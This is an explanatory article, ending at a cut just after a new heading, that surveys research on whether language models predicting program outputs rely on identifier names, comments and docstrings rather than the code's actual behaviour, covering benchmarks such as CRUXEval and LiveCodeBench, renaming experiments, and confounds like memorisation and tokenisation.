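# Do language models trust what code says over what it does?

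## What is the difference between what code says and what it does, and how can trust in the words be tested?

Computers run a program's source code, and people read it to repair or extend it. Some of the text determines what the program does when it runs. Much of the rest is words that programmers write for one another, such as names, notes and short descriptions of what each piece is for. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, receives all of this as a single stream of text. Programmers use these models to write code, explain it and look for mistakes in it.

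When the words in a program match its instructions, a model's answer gives little clue about which of them the model relied on. The two can differ because a programmer changed a function without updating the description above it, chose a poor name in a hurry, or, more rarely, meant to deceive. Researchers have tested models on code whose words are missing or deliberately wrong to see how this affects their answers.

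### Words for people, instructions for the machine

The following function, in the programming language Python, shows the problem on a small scale.

```python
def total_price(prices):
    """Return the sum of all the prices."""
    result = prices[0]
    # add up the basket
    for price in prices:
        if price > result:
            result = price
    return result
```

Suppose the input is the list [3, 5, 2]. The variable `result` starts at 3, the first item. The loop then goes through the list and replaces `result` with any item larger than its current value. Its value becomes 5 at the second item and stays there because 2 is smaller, so the function returns 5. A reader who looked only at the name and the description would have expected 10.

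Three kinds of wording point to that wrong answer. Identifiers, such as `total_price`, `prices`, `price` and `result`, are names that the programmer chose for functions, variables, parameters or classes. The line that starts with a hash sign is a comment. The text in triple quotation marks at the head of the function is a docstring, which describes what the function is meant to do. All of these are textual cues, which suggest the program's behaviour but don't determine it. Behaviour means what the program does when it runs (its outputs, errors and effects), as determined by the rules of the programming language.

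Comments almost never affect what Python code does. Python's syntax ignores them, according to the *Lexical analysis* chapter of the Python documentation. The one exception it gives is a comment in the first two lines of a file that declares the character encoding, which Python needs to decode the file. Someone could change the comment "add up the basket" to "find the largest item", or delete it, and the function would still return 5.

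A docstring is slightly different. The Python Enhancement Proposals, the language's design documents, define it as a string that is the first statement of a function, class or module. Python stores it with the function under the name `__doc__`, so a running program can look it up. If a program prints its docstrings as help text, editing a docstring changes what appears on the screen. `total_price` doesn't use its docstring, so the docstring doesn't affect the number it returns.

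In the running program, identifiers serve only as labels. The name `result` identifies the variable in the last line as the same one used in the loop. Any other name would work, as long as the programmer changes every occurrence and avoids names already in use. (Renaming `price` to `result` would merge two variables into one and break the function.) A consistent renaming is therefore a behaviour-preserving change, meaning that the program still does exactly the same thing after the edit.

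There are exceptions, and an experimenter who overlooks them will test models on broken programs. Python can look up names while a program runs. As Real Python's *getattr()* page explains, the built-in function `getattr()` takes an object and a name as a string, and returns what the object holds under that name. If a shop program calls `getattr(shop, "total_price")` and someone renames the function `total_price` but not the string, the program stops with an error. Names with two underscores at each end, such as `__init__`, have fixed meanings in Python. Other files may also import a function by its name, or pass it an input by the name of the parameter. Careful experimenters leave such cases out and verify the rest, as Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) do in their Face/Off experiments by checking that the program's syntax tree is identical apart from the names.

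Trusting the words is sometimes right. If `total_price` appeared in a real shop's code, the programmer most likely meant to write a sum and got the body wrong, so a model asked to repair the function should probably take the docstring seriously. But a model asked to predict what the function returns for [3, 5, 2] should not rely on the docstring, because the answer is 5 whatever the programmer intended. Tests of trust in the words need questions like this one, where the intention doesn't affect the right answer.

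### Why relying on names is usually sensible

Language models learn from enormous amounts of existing code, which is highly regular. In *On the Naturalness of Software*, Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) argued that programming languages allow almost unlimited variety, but the programs people write are "mostly simple and rather repetitive", so a statistical model can predict them. This idea became known as the naturalness hypothesis.

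They tested this with n-gram models, which guess the next token (a word, name or symbol) from the few tokens before it by counting how often each sequence occurs in a body of training text. Their measure was cross-entropy, the model's average surprise per token:

$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(a_i \mid a_1 \dots a_{i-1})$$

Here $a_1 \dots a_n$ are the tokens of a text the model has not seen, and $p$ is the probability the model gave each token, given the tokens before it. An n-gram model uses only the last few of those earlier tokens. A cross-entropy of 8 bits means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 256 equally likely tokens, while 2 bits corresponds to four. For English, cross-entropy fell from about 10 bits to just under 8 as the models used more context. For ten Java projects it was much lower, in some cases under 2 bits.

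To test whether Java's much stricter grammar explained the whole difference from English, Hindle and colleagues trained a model on one project and tried it on the others. It always did worse on them than on held-out parts of its own project. Part of the regularity therefore comes from each project's habits, including its vocabulary, and not from Java itself.

This supports the claim that code is predictable, but not quite the claim that matters here, that names are accurate. Hindle and colleagues removed all comments before measuring, and they did not measure whether names fit what the code does. It is still an assumption that names are mostly accurate, though a reasonable one, because programmers have to work with each other's code and bad names slow them down.

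*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2022) offers some indirect evidence from neural networks older and much smaller than current language models. The networks had to guess a function's name from its body. When placeholders such as VAR_0 replaced all the identifiers, the F1 score, which rewards correct guesses and penalises both wrong and missing ones, dropped by 13.26% for Java and 30.18% for Python, so the names were evidently useful. But the right answer in this task is itself a name, so the result shows more directly that a program's names are related to each other than that they describe its behaviour.

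The same work shows how variable names, which are often useful clues, can mislead a model. A model correctly named a sorting function "sort". When Gao and colleagues renamed one variable from `arr`, a common abbreviation for an array, to `f`, the model's guess became "open". They say this may be because `f` often stands for a file in training code, and functions that handle files are often called "open".

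The better a reader can follow code, the less weight they should give a function's name when it conflicts with their own reading. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 functions have accurate names and 20 have false ones, and that a reader works out the behaviour correctly nine times in ten, whatever the names. They will misread 98 of the accurately named functions and correctly read 18 of the falsely named ones. When their reading conflicts with the name, the name is usually right, so they should trust it. A reader who goes wrong only once in a thousand functions will misread about one accurately named function and correctly read about 20 falsely named ones, so they should trust the code.

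Researchers have since described code as carrying two channels of information. In *The Naturalness of Software, and the roots and branches thereof*, Devanbu, Hindle and Barr call one noisy and the other formal. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) separate a structural channel, which defines behaviour, from a channel of names and other wording, which conveys intent. This distinction is useful to experimenters because consistent renaming can change the wording and leave the structure unchanged.

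### A question with one right answer

The most suitable task for such experiments is output prediction, in which a model reads a program and an input and states the exact result without running the program. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a standard test of 800 short Python functions. The model sees a line such as `assert f([3, 5, 2]) == ??` and fills in the question marks. Python then runs the completed line, which passes only if the value is right, so no human has to judge the answer.

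Asking a model to summarise a program is a less clear test of reasoning than asking it to predict the output. Le and colleagues showed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a program that plays Minesweeper. With the original names, the model recognised the game. Without them, it described the updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned Minesweeper. The second summary is worse, but it is hard to call it an error of reasoning, because the names really did contain some of what a good summary should include. Missing names don't excuse a wrong output prediction, because the rules of Python and the input determine the answer.

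The usual score is pass@1, which comes from research on models that write code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wanted the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. They let a model make $n$ attempts at each problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average over problems of } \left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

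The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts, drawn at random from the $n$, are all wrong. For $k = 1$ it equals $(n-c)/n$, so the whole expression is $c/n$, the share of correct attempts. If a model answers 5, 5, 10, 5 and 5 for `total_price`, its pass@1 on that program is 0.8. The score for the test is the average pass@1 over all programs.

Some papers also report pass@3, the chance that at least one of three answers is correct. A model with two correct answers out of five has a pass@1 of 0.4 and a pass@3 of 0.9. Pass@1 is the better guide to the question of trust, because a programmer who asks what a function returns normally gets one answer and has no way to pick the best of three.

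### Three versions of the same program

An experimenter would normally start from honest code. The body of the example finds the largest price, so its honest name is `largest_price`, and that version is the original condition. For the neutral renaming, placeholders replace all the identifiers and so remove their meaning:

```python
def func1(var1):
    var2 = var1[0]
    for var3 in var1:
        if var3 > var2:
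            var2 = var3
    return var2
```

The misleading renaming gives the function a name that suggests a different behaviour, in this case `total_price`. (Le and colleagues describe the reverse, a function that computes a sum but is named `compute_max`.) A test of names alone must remove the docstring and the comment from all three versions. Otherwise the neutral version, `func1`, would still carry the description of a sum.

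All three versions return 5 for [3, 5, 2]. A model that used only the instructions should do equally well on each, apart from chance. Any loss in accuracy can be split into two parts. The lost cue is original accuracy minus neutral accuracy, which measures how much the model gained from honest names. Active misdirection is neutral accuracy minus misleading accuracy, which measures the further damage false names do compared with meaningless ones.

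The test needs the neutral version because comparing honest names directly with false ones mixes up two different failings. A model might do badly on `total_price` because the false name misled it, or only because it lacks the help that `largest_price` gave. In the second case, any uninformative name would have hurt it just as much.

Suppose that two models each answer for 100 programs, once per program and condition. The numbers in this table are invented.

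| Condition | Correct answer | Answer that the false name implies | Any other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names, both models | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Neutral names, both models | 84 | 3 | 13 |
| Misleading names, model A | 70 | 18 | 12 |
| Misleading names, model B | 70 | 4 | 26 |

Both models lose 6 percentage points from the missing cue (90 to 84) and another 14 from the misdirection (84 to 70). Their accuracy is the same, but they make different kinds of mistakes. Model A tends to answer 10 for `total_price`, as though the function added up the prices. Model B answers 3, 2 or some other wrong number, so the false names seem to cause errors without steering it toward a particular answer.

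The directional test detects this difference. Before the experiment, the researcher works out which answer would be right for each program if the false cue were true. The score is the share of answers that match it under misleading names, minus the share that match it under neutral names. Model A scores 18 minus 3, or 15 points, and model B scores 4 minus 3, or 1 point.

The subtraction is needed because a model can give the implied answer for reasons other than the name. Loops over lists of numbers very often compute sums, so a careless reader might answer 10 for `func1` as well. Both shares are out of all answers, right and wrong. If the researcher counted only wrong answers, the two conditions would have different denominators (30 under misleading names in the table, 16 under neutral ones), and a change in the overall error rate could look like a change in the direction of the errors.

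The test therefore needs an input for which the two readings give different answers. The lists [5] and [0, 5, 0] don't work, because in each the sum equals the largest item. The false name also has to imply a specific behaviour, as `total_price` does. A name like `process_data` fits almost any behaviour, so there is no particular wrong answer to look for.

### What else can lower a score after renaming

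A fall in accuracy after renaming is weaker evidence than it looks, because renaming changes more than the meaning of the names. It also changes the tokens, which are the chunks that software cuts text into before a language model reads it. The chunks are chosen because they were frequent in a large sample, so common words tend to stay whole, while an unusual name may be split into odd fragments. *TokDrift* (2025) tested the effect of this with edits that altered the chunks but kept the code's behaviour, using nine code models and three tasks: bug fixing, summarising and translation between programming languages. Even for the best-performing model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the result changed 6.09% of the time, and under one of the editing rules up to 60% of the time. None of these tasks was output prediction, so the figures do not carry over directly, but they leave little doubt that the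 form of a name can matter apart from its meaning.

A result from Le and colleagues supports the same point. In one condition, they replaced names with long strings of look-alike characters, which mean nothing and are hard to tell apart. On complex Python classes, the pass@1 of an early 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 fell from 90.0% with the original names to 69.3% with the look-alikes, but only to 88.8% with misleading names. False names did far less harm than unreadable ones, and trust in what names mean is an unlikely explanation for the larger drop. An experiment that used only look-alike names as its "neutral" condition would overstate the effect of removing meaningful names and hide the effect of misleading ones. Placeholders such as `var1` are a milder choice, though even they are rarer in ordinary code than `price`.

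A second rival explanation is that the model recalls a memorised answer from its training data instead of working it out from the code. Public test programs, with their inputs and outputs, may well be in that data. Familiar names could then help the model retrieve the stored answer, so renaming them would lower its score even though it never relied on them as descriptions of the code.

To check for this, Le and colleagues gave the programs new inputs with different correct outputs and counted how often a model returned the old output. For example, a model might return 5 as the largest price in [3, 5, 2, 9] because 5 was correct for the old input. On a set of 96 programs from programming contests, Llama 4 Maverick, a model that Meta released in 2025, gave the old output nine times with the original names, five times with look-alike names and three times with misleading ones. The counts are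 small, but this decline is what we would expect if the model used names to retrieve old outputs. New inputs help expose the problem, and newly written programs are a safer way to avoid it.

Memorisation mostly inflates the gap between original and neutral names, because both renamed versions lose the familiar wording. It has less effect on the gap between neutral and misleading names, which is more sensitive to odd tokens. The directional test is robust to both problems. A name split into awkward tokens may cause a mistake, but there is no reason for that mistake to be 10 in particular.

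Test scores also depend partly on chance. Gu and colleagues found that, on their test of 800 programs, the choice of programs contributed noise of about 1.5 percentage points, while variation between repeated answers to the same question contributed only about 0.2. Noise from the choice of programs shrinks with the square root of the number of programs, so it would be roughly 4 points with 96 programs and 7 points with 37, the sizes of the sets that Le and colleagues used for output prediction. Le and colleagues ran every program five times, which reduces the noise from repeated answers but not the noise from using so few programs.

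Luck matters somewhat less than this suggests, because each program appears under every naming condition. A hard program is hard under all of them, so subtracting one score from another cancels much of the luck. Gu and colleagues saw the same effect when comparing pairs of models on identical programs. Still, one program out of 37 is 2.7 points, so a three-point gap between two naming conditions in a set of that size may be due to a single function. The directional test also needs enough programs. In the invented table, 18 matches against 3 would be hard to attribute to luck, but model B's 4 against 3 could easily be chance.

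## How well do models predict what a program will output?

Any experiment with false names uses a model's score on unaltered code as its baseline, and that score depends heavily on which programs the model sees. Many researchers take their programs from CRUXEval or LiveCodeBench, two tests from 2024. CodeCrash, a later test of misleading comments and hints, reuses both. CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench were not designed to study trust in names, and neither suits that question perfectly, because most names in CRUXEval mean very little and names in LiveCodeBench accurately describe the code.

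### Eight hundred functions named f

Gu and colleagues had Code Llama 34B, an open model from 2023, write the functions for CRUXEval. For each function, they gave the model the name of one of 69 built-in Python operations on strings, lists and dictionaries, and it wrote a function that used the operation, along with five test inputs. They filtered about 102,000 functions, keeping those that were short, ran without errors and needed no difficult arithmetic, and then chose 800 of these at random. They wanted questions that a good programmer could answer in about a minute without taking notes.

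In early 2024, GPT-4 predicted 63% of the outputs correctly when it answered directly, without writing out intermediate steps, and about 82% when it wrote out the steps first. The best open models predicted 44% correctly when they answered directly.

Every function is named `f`, which gives no hint of its behaviour. The parameters and variables keep the names Code Llama chose, but these tend to be words like `text`, `nums` and `string`, which describe a kind of data and not what the function does with it. Many of the functions have no evident purpose that a name could express. For example, one takes a list and appends some of the list's own items to the end.

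The names in CRUXEval's programs give little help, so a high score shows that a model can follow short programs without relying much on names, but not what it would do if a name contradicted the code. A small drop in score after renaming is also hard to interpret, because the original names gave the model little help to lose.

One function is an exception:

```python
def f(prefix, s):
    return str.removeprefix(prefix, s)
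```

The inputs are 'hymi' and 'hymifulhxhzpnyihyf', in that order. Called this way, `str.removeprefix` expects the full string first and the part to remove second, so the function tries to remove the long string from the start of the short one, finds no match, and returns 'hymi'. GPT-4 answered 'fulhxhzpnyihyf', which is what remains after removing 'hymi' from the long string. Gu and colleagues suspect that the name `prefix` misled it. The name does imply that answer, but GPT-4 may instead have mixed up the order of the inputs in an unusual call. CRUXEval has no version with neutral names, which would have helped to decide between the two explanations.

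### Human code with honest names

For the execution task in *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected about 2,000 correct solutions that people had submitted to LeetCode, a programming contest website. They removed programs with long or complicated calculations, which left 479 questions from 85 contest problems. The functions have names such as `minPossibleSum`, so this test is closer to ordinary code than CRUXEval is.

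Because these names are accurate, a model can get the right answer without following the code. If it recognises the problem from the name, it can solve the problem itself, and a correct program will return the same result. LiveCodeBench also includes a task that gives the model the problem statement and an input but no program. Across models, scores on this task and on the execution task had a correlation of 0.96. This would fit with models working from a program's purpose, but it is weak evidence, because strong models did well on all the tasks, and every pair of tasks had a correlation of at least 0.88.

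Models may also score well because they have memorised the answers. LiveCodeBench records when each problem was released, and Jain and colleagues found that some models did far better on problems old enough to be in their training data. When asked to write solutions, DeepSeek's 33B base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September. A related DeepSeek model showed the same trend on the execution task. The monthly figures are based on few problems, but a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

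### Right outputs, wrong steps

A model that gets an output right by recall or by guessing from a name may be unable to predict the steps that lead to it. *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) checks this with a test called REval. For selected lines in existing test programs, REval asks whether the line runs for a given input, what value and type a variable has afterwards, and which line runs next. It also asks what the program finally outputs.

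GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the 15 models from 2023 and 2024, correctly answered 83% of the questions about outputs, 88% about whether a line runs, 71% about variables, and 58% about the next line. The 15 models averaged 62% on outputs but only 19% on the next line.

REval also has a consistency score. A model earns full marks on an item for four right answers, and partial credit if its first answers are right and all the later ones are wrong. It earns nothing if a right answer follows a wrong one. GPT-4 Turbo scored 42.5 out of 100, and the average was 10.3.

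This score is based on the idea that nobody should know the output without knowing the steps, which seems too strict. Someone who sees that `largest_price` keeps the largest item can find the 5 in [3, 5, 2] without tracking the variable. A right output with wrong steps may come from a sensible shortcut like this, a guess based on the name, or memory, and the score doesn't distinguish between these.

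*CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) asked models about intermediate values and also tested whether their answers stay correct across different programs for the same problem. It used 60 problems and 255 correct programs written by models from five companies. A model passes a problem only if it correctly predicts every output of every program for that problem. Without instructions to work step by step, GPT-5 got about 95% of the programs right and passed 85% of the problems, while Claude 4.5 got 90% and passed 66%.

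The gap between GPT-5's two figures is weak evidence of sensitivity to style. Each problem has about four versions, and 0.95 to the fourth power is roughly 0.81, so scattered errors alone would produce a gap of this size. A better sign is that models usually did best on programs from their own family. But those programs differ in structure as well as in names, so the result provides little evidence about names in particular.

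In CoRE, GPT-5 answered only 19% of the questions about intermediate values correctly, but 65% when told to execute the program step by step. Gao, Peng and colleagues conclude that models often reach the right output without following the execution. There are reasons to doubt the size of the effect. Claude 4.5 scored 62% on the same questions without the extra instruction. OpenAI's o3 scored 10% without it and 68% with it, even though o3 is trained to reason at length before answering, whether or not it is told to. The basic prompt in the paper's appendix is about completing a program's final output, so GPT-5 and o3 may often have given that instead of the intermediate value. The published pass rates also fit a set of 91 problems, not the 60 the paper describes, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

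### Small changes to familiar programs

In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) made small changes to CRUXEval. They tested 11 open models with at most 14 billion parameters, plus OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

First, they changed only the inputs. A program altered each original input but kept its type, so a list of numbers might become a slightly different list of numbers. Running the function in Python then gave the correct output. For 684 of the 800 functions, they obtained ten new inputs on which the function ran without errors.

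Separate experiments used the same inputs but edited the functions without changing their behaviour. Some edits altered the structure, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or adding code that never runs. Another replaced all the identifiers with names drawn at random from 50 popular Python projects, with common names more likely to be drawn. The new names are real words unrelated to the program, and they don't consistently suggest some other behaviour, so this is neither neutral nor misleading renaming as defined earlier. Because the names are common, odd tokens are less of a problem than with look-alike strings.

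They also tried new instructions on the first set of questions, asking the models to track types and consider that the program might stop with an error. The table gives the percentage of correct outputs for the three commercial models.

| What changed | GPT-5 Nano | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.8 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Only the inputs | 96.6 | 79.6 | 99.4 |
| Only the instructions to the model | 97.1 | 76.2 | 99.4 |
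| Only the structure of the program | 87.9 | 76.4 | 95.8 |
| Only the identifiers | 93.9 | 75.8 | 98.4 |

The first three rows cover the 684 functions. The last two draw on the full set of 800, where the unchanged scores were 97.2, 99.2 and 99.2.

GPT-5.2's score fell from 99% to between 76% and 80% under each of four quite different changes. It lost about 23 points when the names changed, almost 20 when only the inputs changed, and 23 when only the instructions changed. Reliance on names can't explain the last two losses, because the names stayed the same, so the first loss may not show heavy reliance on names either. Since such different changes led to similar scores, the 99% is the score that needs explaining.

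Memorised answers are the most natural explanation. CRUXEval had been public for almost two years when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If the model had learned the answers along with the test's usual wording, any change to the text could interfere with recall, and the model would have to work out the answer instead. The result with new instructions fits this explanation well. Under the usual instructions, GPT-5.2 scored almost 20 points higher on the original inputs than on the changed ones. Under the new instructions, it scored 76.2% on the original inputs and 76.0% on the changed ones. If the changed inputs were simply harder, the gap should have remained.

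Lost recall does not explain every wrong answer. In about 4% of the cases that GPT-5.2 had previously answered correctly, the new instructions led it to predict an error that never happens. A more direct test of memorisation would be to count how often it gave the old output for a new input, as Le and colleagues did with Llama 4 Maverick. Spiess and colleagues report no such count, so memorisation is a likely explanation but has not been established.

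The settings may matter too. Spiess and colleagues used each company's default configuration because, they said, developers often leave it alone, and they told the models to output only the answer. They don't say how much reasoning, if any, the defaults allowed first. If GPT-5.2 answered directly while GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro reasoned first, that could explain why the small, cheap Nano beat GPT-5.2 by 17 points on new inputs. They suggest instead that Nano is a compressed version of GPT-5 and that compression made it less prone to overfitting, but they did not test this. Both explanations could be true, since a model that can't work through a program has more to gain from a remembered answer. Until someone repeats the experiment with the amount of reasoning held fixed, 76% to 80% is a poor guide to GPT-5.2's best performance.

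A stricter measure from the same experiment is the share of functions for which a model predicted all ten new outputs correctly. That share was 97% for Gemini 3 Pro, 83% for GPT-5 Nano, 56% for GPT-5.2 and 33% for Nemotron 14B, the best open model. GPT-5.2 predicted 79.6% of individual outputs correctly, so if its errors had been spread randomly, it would have predicted all ten outputs for only about 10% of functions (0.796^10 ≈ 0.10). Its errors were therefore concentrated in certain functions, which looks more like difficulty with particular programs than occasional slips.

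One source of difficulty is the number of decisions (loop checks and conditions) a program makes as it runs. Averaged over all 14 models, accuracy fell from 59% on runs with at most one decision to 34% on runs with more than 27. Gemini 3 Pro showed no such decline.

All 14 models lost some accuracy after the renaming. The average loss was 4.3 points, or 2.8 without GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3 Pro's loss of 0.9 points could easily be chance. So irrelevant names did limited harm on short functions whose original names were not very informative. These results don't show whether the same models would be misled by a specific false name such as `total_price`.

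GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro date from late 2025 and are no longer the strongest models. Newer results, from August 2026, cover only small models. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed, 2026) reused the changed inputs to test four models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. With reasoning off, Qwen3-4B got 72% of the outputs right, Qwen3-8B 75%, Gemma-4-E2B 82% and Gemma-4-E4B 90%.

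The last of these scores puts Gemma-4-E4B, which is small enough to run on modest hardware, 10 points above GPT-5.2. The comparison is probably unfair to GPT-5.2, which was told to give only the answer. Switching reasoning off removes the separate reasoning text, but the model can still write out steps in its reply. Faisal and colleagues write that they preferred the changed inputs because models score near the ceiling on the original items and drop sharply on new inputs. In the results above, only GPT-5.2 shows this pattern.

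### When a program stops with an error

Some of the changed inputs made a function fail. Spiess and colleagues gave 834 of these cases to the three commercial models with the usual CRUXEval instructions. The right answer was now the specific error, such as the TypeError that Python raises when a program checks whether a word is greater than a number. GPT-5.2 identified the error in 15% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 49% and GPT-5 Nano in 72%.

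These models predict ordinary outputs well, and their low scores here were largely due to the instructions, which told them to fill in a value and gave two worked examples, both of functions that return a value. The models could already recognise most of the errors. After the researchers added a sentence about errors and replaced one example with a function that fails, GPT-5.2 reached 81%, Gemini 3 Pro 98% and GPT-5 Nano 88%.

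This result has some bearing on whether models trust words over behavior, although the misleading words were in the request, not the program. The request suggested that the function would return something, and the models often answered as if it would, even when the code plainly failed. Tests of false names or comments need to account for this, because a model may accept a false description when it treats the description as part of the task.

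Some of the difficulty was real, at least for small models. Faisal and colleagues asked explicitly whether each program would raise an error and, if so, which one. With reasoning off, the four models they tested answered correctly between 45% and 72% of the time. In one example, a function checks whether each item in a list is less than zero, and the list contains an empty string. Python can't compare a string with a number, so the function fails, but the model predicted that it would run normally.

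### Correct answers with faulty explanations

All of these scores count a correct answer as a success, however the model reached it. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, 2025) tested six open models with at most 8 billion parameters on LiveCodeBench's execution task and asked each model to explain its prediction. Four of the models could try again after being told an answer was wrong, with a limit of five attempts. Human experts then judged whether the explanations for the correct answers were logically sound.

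The share of correct answers that came with flawed reasoning ranged from 13% for Qwen2.5-Coder to 61% for Llama 3.2, the smallest of the six models and the only one the researchers counted as general-purpose. It was 16% for SemCoder, which was trained to describe how programs execute, 42% for GraniteCode, and about half for CodeGemma and Mistral. The researchers treat correct answers with flawed reasoning as guesses. Some probably were, especially where a model had several attempts at a question with few plausible answers. But a model's written explanation doesn't always reflect how it arrived at its answer, so a flawed explanation doesn't prove that the model guessed.

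Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also changed programs from both LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval in five ways that preserve their behaviour. They renamed variables, reversed comparisons (`n % 2 == 0` became `0 == n % 2`), swapped the two branches of `if` statements, turned `for` loops into `while` loops, and moved the last one or two passes of a loop outside it. The new variable names were random strings; in `minPossibleSum`, for instance, `arr` became `eAJMfVcq`. SemCoder had predicted the original function's output correctly, with sound reasoning, but got the renamed version wrong.

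Average accuracy hardly showed such failures. Renaming changed the models' scores by between −6 and +1 points on LiveCodeBench and by between −3 and +3 on CRUXEval. But the models did not always get the same programs right before and after renaming. The researchers also counted how many programs a model got right in the original version or in at least one edited version. With renaming, counting this way raised Qwen2.5-Coder's score on LiveCodeBench from 62% to 83%, and SemCoder's from 48% to 72%. So for each model, more than a fifth of the programs went from wrong to right when a name became gibberish. Since average scores barely moved, many other programs must have gone from right to wrong.

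This count can't fall as a model is given more versions, just as pass@3 is never lower than pass@1. When Orvalho and Kwiatkowska combined all five kinds of edit, Qwen2.5-Coder's figure rose to 93%, but part of that increase comes from having more attempts. They kept randomness in the answers low, which helps, but they report no comparison with repeated attempts at the unchanged programs, so it is hard to say how many of the changed answers were due to the edits.

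Renaming raised the count more than any structural edit did for all six models on CRUXEval and for five of the six on LiveCodeBench. This doesn't establish that names matter more to these models than structure, because renaming also had more opportunities to change an answer. Every program has names to change, but some have no loop or `if` statement. The new names were also random strings, so the unfamiliar tokens, rather than the loss of the old names' meaning, may have affected the models' answers.

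## What happens to predictions when names are removed or made misleading?

Replacing a name with a random string such as `eAJMfVcq` removes the name's meaning and makes the code harder to read. To find out which effect causes a wrong answer, an experimenter has to test the same program with several kinds of new names. Le and colleagues tried four kinds in *When Names Disappear* (October 2025).

### Four ways to rename a program

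The neutral names were placeholders such as `class1`, `method1` and `var1`. The look-alike names resembled long rows of ones, and two could differ only in length. A third set used words from unrelated fields, such as `adrenaline_fd` and `glucagon_d6` from medicine. The misleading names suggested a behaviour that the code did not have.

Le and colleagues took 96 contest solutions from LiveCodeBench and 37 Python classes from ClassEval, keeping only programs with complicated branching. (A class bundles data with the functions that work on it.) They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Coder 480B, an open coding model from Alibaba. All four models date from 2024 or 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026.

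The prompts told the models to work through the code step by step. The prompt for contest solutions also asked for the actual output "even if the function is incorrect or incomplete". These instructions discourage guessing from a name, so the results may understate how much names influence a model that answers directly. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

| Programs | Model | Original | Neutral | Look-alike | Unrelated field | Misleading |
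|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest | GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Contest | Qwen3-Coder | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| Contest | DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Contest | Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |
| Classes | GPT-4o | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
| Classes | Qwen3-Coder | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| Classes | DeepSeek V3 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
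| Classes | Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |

Of the 32 scores on renamed programs, 31 are lower than the same model's score with the original names. The drops range from 0.2 to almost 24 points.

The paper's abstract and conclusion are hard to reconcile on these results. The abstract reports "consistent reductions on execution tasks", while the conclusion calls performance on those tasks "largely invariant except where names are semantically active". The table fits the abstract better. The conclusion describes DeepSeek V3 reasonably well on contest solutions, where three of the four schemes lowered its score by about 2 points or less, but it poorly describes Llama 4 Maverick, which lost 15 points there from neutral names alone.

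### False names did little extra harm

Active misdirection is accuracy with meaningless names minus accuracy with misleading ones. Lower scores after renaming don't show that the false names misled the models, so this difference is a better measure. On contest solutions, it was −6.8 points for GPT-4o and −10.2 for Llama 4 Maverick, so both did better with misleading names than with meaningless ones. It was 0.7 points for Qwen3-Coder and 1.4 for DeepSeek V3. On the classes, it ranged from −3.3 to 2.7 points, and 2.7 points is one class out of 37.

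The look-alike names produced the lowest score in six of the eight rows. On contest solutions, GPT-4o scored almost as well with misleading names as with the originals (82.3% against 82.9%), but only 68.7% with look-alikes. This suggests that the drop comes more from difficulty reading the code than from trusting the names. A model that writes out its steps has to copy the right name every time, which is harder when several are nearly identical. Misleading names are ordinary words, which may be why GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick did better with them than with `var1` and `var2`.

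The models could still have trusted false names to some extent without it showing in these averages. Readable words may help with some programs while their false meaning hurts with others, and the two effects would partly cancel. Counting how many wrong answers matched the behaviour that the false names implied could reveal this, but Le and colleagues did not do so. Shen and colleagues later ran a similar directional test on other tasks.

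It is also unclear how they calculated the contest scores. They say they averaged five runs, but 96 programs answered five times make 480 answers, and no whole number out of 480 gives 98.6%. All 40 published contest scores, including those for pass@3, match a whole number out of 147 if the percentage is rounded down, so perhaps some programs had more than one test input. If so, GPT-4o gave 121 correct answers with misleading names and 101 with look-alike names, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. A gap of one or two points would be only two or three answers.

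Two small reasoning models showed a different pattern in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026), which compared people and models on 20 short functions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, from January 2025, predicted 63.8% of the outputs correctly with original names, 64.2% with neutral names and 51.8% with misleading ones. SmolLM3-3B went from 45.0% to 44.0% and then to 34.2%. Relying on the misleading names would produce scores like these, but with so few functions, two or three could account for a 12-point drop.

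An older experiment on a different task gave results closer to the contest results. In *SpecEval*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2024) gave six models 204 Java programs with formal specifications, which state exactly what a program does for every permitted input. In one task, the model had to pick the best of four specifications. GPT-4 chose correctly 89.7% of the time with the original names, 81.4% with random five-character names, and 84.3% when each program's own names were shuffled among its variables. Real words in the wrong places therefore did slightly less harm than random characters. Ma and colleagues also tried three edits to the programs' structure, but random names had the largest average effect on four of the six models.

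### Old outputs for new inputs

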